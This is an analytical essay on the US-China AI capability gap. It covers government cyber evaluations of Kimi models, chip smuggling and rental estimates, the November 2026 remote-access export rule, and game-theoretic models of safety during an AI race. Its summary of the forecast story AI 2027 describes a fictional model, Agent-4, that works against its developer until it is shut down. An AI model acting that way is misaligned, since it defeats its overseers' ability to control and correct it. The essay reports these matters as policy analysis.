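On 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the British and American institutes published their joint test of the model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The scores that Shen reported, 32% for K3 against 76% for the top American models, came from ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the top models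 achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The assessment also found that K3 reached step 17 on average on the 32-step range, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

These wide gaps need not mean a long lag. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 41% for GPT-5.5, which was then less than three months old, and 38% for Opus 4.8. K3 was not far below either model. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that report and 24% in the joint one. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. If K3 falls between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, it was about three to five months behind.

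The institutes could run only a few tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Its overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores came from a wider range of tasks, so its margin of error was larger. K3 completed the 32-step range in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range, but the simulated network had no active defenders and its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

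Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its parameters in November. It did much better than K3. On three new ranges with stronger security, it performed about as well as Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" while the capabilities available to everyone had increased. In July, AISI had been unsure whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that American models made in the spring.

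This match rests on few attempts. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro completed one range, a small corporate network called Doing Life, in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With ten attempts each, either model could easily be twice as reliable as the other. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) explains that AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards for the test and used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and each successful run cost about $42.

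Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. By then, OpenAI's closed models GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed it, according to Kovacs (2026) in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

### Models that companies have not released

All these estimates compare release dates, but a company can use a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. scaling01 notes that the version they used may not have been the final one.

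The lag between finished models equals the lag between released ones, plus the time the American company waited before release, minus the time the Chinese company waited. Suppose a Chinese model is released eight months after a comparable American one. If the American company waited six weeks and the Chinese company waited two, the lag between the finished models is about nine months. If American companies then start waiting four months and Chinese companies still wait two weeks, the lag between released models falls to about five and a half months, although the lag between finished ones is still about nine.

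In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their most capable models because they were unsure which ones the law would let them release, and that this made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. The analyst also thought that longer safety testing at American companies might add about a month to the lag. American companies released much stronger models that autumn, and the gap on Artificial Analysis's index widened. This fits the suspicion but does not confirm it, because those companies may have finished the new models after July.

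CAISI's May estimate covered only publicly released models, so it left out Mythos Preview. Including it would have made the American lead in points look larger, especially in cyber. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview later scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. But V4 would still have matched GPT-5, so by CAISI's method its lag would have remained eight months.

Whether unreleased models matter depends on how the estimate is used. AISI wants to know when attackers will be able to download a given ability, so release dates are the right measure. How long one country could pause for safety work depends on what each side has already built, including unreleased models, and outsiders have to infer that.

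Chinese developers limit some abilities before release too. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the parameters. The model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges may therefore have been weaker at hacking than Moonshot's internal version.

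## Smuggled chips, rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese developers use many chips that are smuggled into the country or rented from data centres abroad. These chips don't appear in Nvidia's sales to China or in Huawei's output. On 11 November 2026, Grunewald estimated that the two sources together probably make up almost half of China's compute. Five days later, the US government filed a rule restricting the rentals.

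### Adding up China's compute

China's usable compute comes from chips bought legally from foreign companies, chips from Chinese companies, smuggled chips and rented chips. ChinaTalk estimated the amount from each source in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese companies' chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
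| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

On these figures, smuggled and rented chips supply 52% of the total, close to Grunewald's "almost half". The share is very uncertain. With the other two parts at their central estimates, it falls to 37% if the smuggled and rented estimates are both at the bottom of their ranges and rises to 70% if both are at the top.

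Legal imports are the easiest part to count because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. The main uncertainty is how many A100s China bought before October 2022, when Nvidia sold the same chip everywhere. Nvidia later designed separate models for China alone, so analysts know where those went. The H20 accounts for almost half of the legal total, and its H100-equivalent score understates how well it serves users because it has fast memory.

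Huawei made over three-quarters of the Chinese companies' compute. Calling all of it domestic would overstate China's own production, because enough TSMC dies reached Huawei despite the export controls to make every Ascend chip in ChinaTalk's count.

One reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the speaker meant 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. It equals about 800,000 in 8-bit arithmetic, which ChinaTalk uses. The official figure is therefore a poor check on ChinaTalk's estimate unless we know which arithmetic the speaker meant.

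### Why smuggled and rented chips are hard to count

Analysts estimate smuggling by extrapolating from the cases they know about. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk took that figure and added an estimate for 2025. It raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after a single piece of news, the American charges over servers made by Supermicro.

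Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with the alleged smuggling cases, which added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected cases, which gave 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave 700,000. Combining the two produced the central estimate of 660,000.

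The least certain number is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. Each detected chip represents ten smuggled chips if the share is 10%, but only 1.25 if it is 80%.

Epoch AI put its 660,000 at about a third of China's compute, not counting rented chips. Adding ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips to the total lowers the share to a little over a fifth.

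The estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about the number of sellers and how much each sells. Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS estimate and commented on Epoch AI's. If CNAS misjudged the black market, the error probably affects all three.

Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company and that most went on to China, but the indictment traces only $510 million of them there. Grunewald uses power capacity to check whether the servers could be running in Thailand. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of them, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre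 capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts, so the servers are unlikely to all be running there.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to trace 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or half of one percent of the amount in the Supermicro allegation. C4ADS considered its count almost certainly too low, because it covered only six months of records and only documents that named the chips.

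Rented compute is also hard to count. Renting was generally legal, so prosecutors did not investigate it, and cloud companies did not have to report who their customers were. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer. It therefore listed known projects, such as ByteDance's use of an Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the total to allow for projects it had missed.

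Renting a small share of American compute would add a lot to China's. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projected that in 2026 China would own less than 5% as much compute as the United States. Suppose China owns five chips for every hundred American ones. If Chinese companies rent three of the hundred, they can use 60% more compute than they own, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 20 to 1 to about 12 to 1. Analysts who agree on how many chips each country owns can therefore publish very different ratios, depending on how they treat rented chips.

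ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on rented chips abroad, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. A reader replied that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. The reader has a point, because chips in training mostly exchange data with other chips in the same data centre, so their distance from China matters little. A company would have more trouble combining chips scattered across many sites.

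### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, which began as a spin-off of the Chinese games company 7Road, buys Nvidia servers, installs them in South-East Asia and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. According to press reports that Grunewald cites, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

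Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has not said how many were in those warehouses. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

The 50,000 missing chips were the difference between a minimum figure for imports and the number counted at the sites Nvidia had visited by then. Some could have been in storage or at a site the auditors had not reached, and others could have gone to China. Nvidia's later statement supports the innocent explanation, but Nvidia made the chips and had an interest in finding them. A published list matching serial numbers to locations would be much better evidence.

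Epoch AI converted the 50,000 chips into 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most were apparently B200s, each with about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. It allowed for the possibility that none had reached China.

The missing chips' effect on an estimate of China's total compute depends on what happened to them. If they are running in Malaysia for Alibaba, they count as remote access, and if they are in China, they count as smuggled. The total is the same in both cases. If they are sitting unused in a warehouse, they should not count at all. An analyst who adds one source's smuggling figure to another's rental figure could also count the same chips twice.

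### Blackwell traces in six Chinese models

Published models can also contain evidence of restricted chips. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue reported in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that six Chinese models contain traces of Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after Hopper, which includes the H100 and H800. Exporters need a licence to send Blackwell chips to China, and nobody has reported one.

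Before training a model, its developer fills it with random numbers. The computer generates them from a starting number called a seed, and their arrangement depends on how many processor cores the chip has. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for those that would reproduce the traces.

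With so many combinations, some will seem to match by accident. DePue calculated that the best accidental match would be about eight standard deviations above chance. The strongest match for each of the six models was 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

| Model | Developer | Matching chips | Estimated number used in training |
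|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | no separate estimate |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | 500 to 600 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100 to 1,650 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the six models may come from only five large training runs.

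The traces are strong evidence that each developer had access to at least one Blackwell chip when it created the model. DePue infers that the developer also trained the model on Blackwell chips, which is likely but not certain. The numbers in the table depend on that inference and on each model's size, its training data and an assumed training run of about two to three months. Specially configured AMD chips, which also need a licence, could leave the same traces. DePue rules them out for V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for the rest.

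The traces do not show where the chips were. A Chinese company that rented Blackwells in Malaysia in 2025 was generally acting legally, but its model would look the same as one trained on smuggled chips in Shanghai, so telling the two cases apart requires other evidence. For Moonshot, Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings indicating that the company rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the filings, the firm renting them out distributes drones and had bought the servers from an online liquor retailer's subsidiary. Moonshot disputes this account.

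The traces also reveal little about China's total compute. Even 3,000 Blackwells equal only about 7,500 H100s, or 0.3% of ChinaTalk's total. According to a press report that DePue cites, suppliers were installing about 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance at a single site in Malaysia. That site could train a dozen models of K3's size at once.

Several developers seem to have managed without Blackwells. The newest models that DePue could examine from Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai all matched Hopper chips, although CAISI had put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The method requires a model's published parameters, so it can't show which chips Chinese companies use for models they keep private.

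### Distillation as a substitute for chips

A developer short of chips can also distil a competitor's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The competitor has already paid for the experiments and training that made the answers good, and it generates them on its chips, so no chips have to cross a border. Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, has accused them of doing this with its model Claude.

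Distillation doesn't take much text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) reports that one team distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about four billion tokens, and suggests that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Even the larger figure is less than 1% of DeepSeek V3's training data.

The essay is about whether a company with a tenth of its competitors' compute can make up the difference. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A method helps the company with less compute catch up only if it helps that company more than its competitors.

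By that test, inventing better methods probably does not favour the poorer company. A chip shortage gives it a reason to look for savings, but testing new ideas also takes chips, and richer companies can pay more for researchers. Copying published ideas is quicker than inventing new ones. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But a company that copies a method still needs months for its own training run, and American companies can copy Chinese methods too.

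Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI's evidence for the size of the benefit is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, although other improvements contributed to that saving. Small models also lose much of the teacher's ability. On the AIME mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

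Epoch AI guessed that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. With a threefold saving, a company with a tenth of its competitor's compute could do about as well as if it had three-tenths. The saving may be larger on a narrow set of tests than across everything a model has to do. This could help explain why Chinese models have looked closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on CAISI's private ones.

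American companies can limit distillation by keeping their strongest models private or restricting who uses them. A developer that distils also still needs chips for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Chip controls give Chinese developers more reason to distil, but also limit how much they can add to what they copy.

### The rule on remote access

BIS held in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

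BIS filed a rule narrowing this exemption on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there.
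- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer qualifies as American-owned.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not meant for a data centre. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips through a proxy, as happened when TSMC's dies reached Huawei.

"Significant" means a total performance score above 12 million, using the measure from the 2023 chip rule. That threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. By DePue's best estimates, all five of the large Blackwell training runs exceeded it, the biggest by a factor of six to nine. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have exceeded it too.

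BIS counts data centres together if an operator has linked them to share work. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would work for serving users, who need only one small group of chips at a time, but it would be a poor way to train a large model.

The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes. Data centres that were providing significant compute to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), in ChinaTechNews, reports that officials will decide applications case by case, so the effect depends heavily on how many they approve.

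The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no estimate of how much compute Chinese companies were renting, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) justified the rule by the need to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. That justification does not require an estimate, but without a starting figure, officials will find it hard to show later how much the rule reduced Chinese compute. Licence applications may give them better data if operators have to describe their Chinese customers.

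The same announcement said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The timing suggests that political pressure over enforcement mattered more than any new estimate of China's capability.

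### Megaspeed on the Entity List

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS will apply a presumption of denial to applications to supply any of the seven.

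BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out that BIS did not say in the notice that any diversion had occurred. The listing therefore does not establish what happened to the 50,000 chips. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reported that American and Singaporean investigations were still under way.

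The government had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list in June 2025, 17 months before the government's listing. The government's listing blocks future purchases but does not recover the chips Megaspeed already has. The remote-access rule may affect those chips more, because Megaspeed's data centres now need a licence to keep providing significant compute to Chinese customers.

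McGuire questioned whether the listing would stop purchases of AI chips. The listing lacked a footnote that BIS usually adds to extend a listing to foreign-made products containing American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that its existing rules on advanced chips already apply worldwide. Morrison Foerster says the November rule kept the worldwide reach of those controls, which supports BIS's reading.

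Congress may go further. By late November, lawmakers planned to attach several export-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*. OpenAI and other leading American developers, which compete with Chinese developers, supported the export-control bills.

### Delay at Chinese developers and forecasts of a wider gap

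Two weeks after the rule took effect, the evidence that it would slow Chinese developers was still mostly prediction. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report from 27 November, named Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot as companies whose progress the tighter restrictions could slow. The gap on Artificial Analysis's index had widened that autumn, but developers had trained the models it compared before the rule existed, and existing chip rentals could continue into February.

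Limits on renting could take effect faster than limits on sales. DeepSeek kept its H800s after Nvidia had to stop selling them, but a company that rents chips loses access to them when the contract ends. That company may be able to replace some with smuggled chips. During the H20 ban between April and July 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Epoch AI. Closing one route can therefore reduce China's compute by less than that route supplied.

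On 2 December the research firm Rhodium Group compared two American policies in *Recursive Self-Denial*. The first, a transactional approach, would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the second, the United States would strictly enforce controls on renting and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium divided the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including rented compute.

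| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American providers | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium expects the 2027 ratio to be 12 to 1 with strict enforcement and 6 to 1 without it. If America's total is the same in both cases, strict enforcement would halve the compute available to Chinese companies. A cut of roughly that size makes sense if smuggled and rented chips supply almost half of that compute, as Grunewald estimates, and H200s supply some more.

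Doubling the ratio would lengthen America's lead in compute by about seven and a half months if its compute triples every year, or by six months if it quadruples. The extra lead in models could be shorter, because Chinese developers can still distil American models and copy published methods.

By 2030 the result depends mostly on how many chips China can make. Under strict enforcement, the ratio would be 17 with slower growth in Chinese production and 5 with fast growth. Under the transactional policy, it would be 5 with slower growth and 3 with fast growth. Strict enforcement would therefore leave the United States further ahead in either case, but the difference between the policies would be smaller if Chinese production grew fast.

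Those comparisons assume that American policy does not affect Chinese production. If strict enforcement caused China's production to grow quickly instead of slowly, the 2030 ratio would be 5 to 1 under either policy. Strict enforcement would then widen the American lead around 2027 but not in 2030. The experts in the AFP report expected the restrictions to give Beijing more incentive to develop advanced chips. But Beijing was already holding back H200 imports that Washington had approved, so looser controls would probably not have kept Chinese production growing slowly.

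The value of a temporary lead depends on when AI systems can build their successors without human help. If that happens while the ratio is largest, the country with more compute could pull away quickly. Rhodium describes this as the central disagreement between those who, like Anthropic, want the tightest possible controls and those who, like Nvidia's Jensen Huang, want to keep China buying American technology.

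Rhodium thinks a mixture of the two policies is most likely. Changes in who has influence at the White House and worries about Chinese retaliation would keep Washington from committing fully to either, while Beijing would continue to replace American chips.

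## The case for a single project that uses its lead for safety

One argument for a large lead over China is that it would let American developers slow down to work on safety. Suppose a company is close to building AI that people might not be able to control, and its researchers need six more months to make it safe. If a rival is one month behind, a six-month delay lets the rival get there first, perhaps with fewer precautions. If the rival is two years behind, the company can take the six months and still be first.

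Supporters of a single project want the United States and its allies to pool the compute and staff of several AI developers in one effort. They argue that it would move faster than any one company and so have a larger lead, and that the government could guard it closely against spies. The project would slow down when its systems became dangerous.

How much compute a country pools in one project could matter more than its national total. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, and OpenAI had 5 to 10%. China as a whole had about 15%. If China put two-thirds of its share into one project, that project would have at least as much compute as OpenAI, even though the United States had several times as much as China in total.

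### From *Superintelligence* to *AI 2027*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the reasoning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a project that built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might become powerful enough to stop anyone else from building one. The lead it would need depends on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If that takes days or weeks, a lead of a few months would let the first project finish before the second began. If it takes decades, several projects would be going through it at the same time. Bostrom also expected rival projects to skimp on safety, and favoured collaboration for that reason.

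In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a government-led American project with a comfortable lead over China, part of which it could spend on safety. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Amodei later suggested a similar plan that would spend six months of a two-year lead on safety.

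The idea of a national project soon reached Congress, but without the slowdown. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. The programme's stated purpose was "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.

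*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, works through a slowdown month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one, DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. By September DeepCent is two months behind, although a shortage of compute limits it to about half OpenBrain's speed.

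That month OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. In one of the story's two endings, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain has lost its lead by December, and it does not have a model with the goals its researchers intended until January.

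OpenBrain regains its lead because it has more compute. In November the president uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. By February 2028 OpenBrain's latest model speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. In this story, a two-month lead is too short for the safety work, and the plan succeeds only because pooling compute lets OpenBrain win the lead back. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

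### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the pressure to skimp on safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as one extra unit of capability. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

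A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

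(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ

This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, so its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff by letting the leader win, since half of 0.4 is also 0.2. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing.

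| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.25 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In the model, halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. The model therefore supports diplomacy as strongly as it supports export controls or a single project.

The model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. It also measures the lead in units of capability, not months. To convert months into those units, we need to know how many months a team would save by dropping all precautions. If it would save 10, an eight-month lead counts as 0.8, and at an enmity of 0.5 the leader can take every precaution. If it would save 40, the same lead counts as 0.2, and the chance of disaster at that enmity is 60%.

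The model also supports merging teams. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, all capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster with *n* teams is *n*/(*n* + 1). Merging four Western teams out of a field of five would leave two teams and lower the risk from 83% to 67%, even if the merged team were no more capable than its parts, and a larger lead could lower it further.

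### When knowing a rival's capability raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues found that better information could make the race more dangerous. They compared races in which each team knew no team's capability, only its own, or every team's. The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1. Capabilities range from 0 to a maximum, and a higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

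| Maximum capability | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A highly capable team that does not know its rival's position will probably win anyway, so it can be careful. If it learns that the rival is just behind, it has to cut safety to stay ahead. Public information therefore makes close races dangerous even between two very capable teams. At lower enmity, public information can reduce the danger instead. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster is 42% with public information and 56% when each team knows only its own capability.

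In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the better performer wins. A team's performance is still its capability minus its safety. If one team's performance is 0.2 higher, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and almost always when *m* is 30. When decisiveness is very high, their model gives the original result of lead divided by enmity.

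Public information is safer when luck helps decide the race, because a small advantage then doesn't guarantee victory and a team gains less by cutting corners to get just ahead. Teams that learn they are far apart also compete less. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. They infer that scientists' confidence about what it takes to build a technology can indicate how decisive the race is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the American government was spending heavily to finish first.

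A wrong estimate can be worse than none, because a leader that overestimates its rival gives up safety to win a race it is already winning. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, the United States learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four.

The claim that distant followers give up is less certain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, though it tested people playing a game rather than governments. An earlier model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* also complicates the case for a large lead. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

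Real AI developers know more about their rivals than in the private case and less than in the public case, because they can test a rival's released models but not its internal ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by making a firm's capabilities visible only after a delay. In such a race, a leader could slow down based on an outdated estimate of its rivals' capabilities.

### How long a lead lasts during a slowdown

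Suppose a rival needs *L* months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader slows to a fraction *p* of the rival's pace. Each month, the rival makes one month of progress and the leader makes *p* months, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *p* months. The lead runs out after *L*/(1 − *p*) months.

| Lead at the start | Leader stops completely | Leader works at half the rival's pace | Leader works at three-quarters of the rival's pace |
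|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |

A leading project that slows capabilities work to half pace keeps its lead twice as long as one that stops, but does the same total amount of safety work. Suppose the leader and its rival have equal resources, and the leader shifts all the effort it removes from capabilities to safety. With an eight-month lead, it can do eight months of full-time safety work or 16 months of half-time work. Continuing at half pace lets researchers test their methods on newer systems, which may be more dangerous, while stopping limits them to today's systems.

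A leader with more resources than its rival can do more safety work than its head start alone would allow. Suppose its normal pace is twice the rival's, as OpenBrain's is in *AI 2027* after the theft. It can then put half of its effort into safety and still match the rival's speed, so its lead never runs out. This is the best argument for pooling compute, because a larger share of compute supports continuous safety work, whereas a head start can be used only once. The ratio of the two countries' compute may therefore be a better guide than the lag between their best models to how long the leader can prioritize safety.

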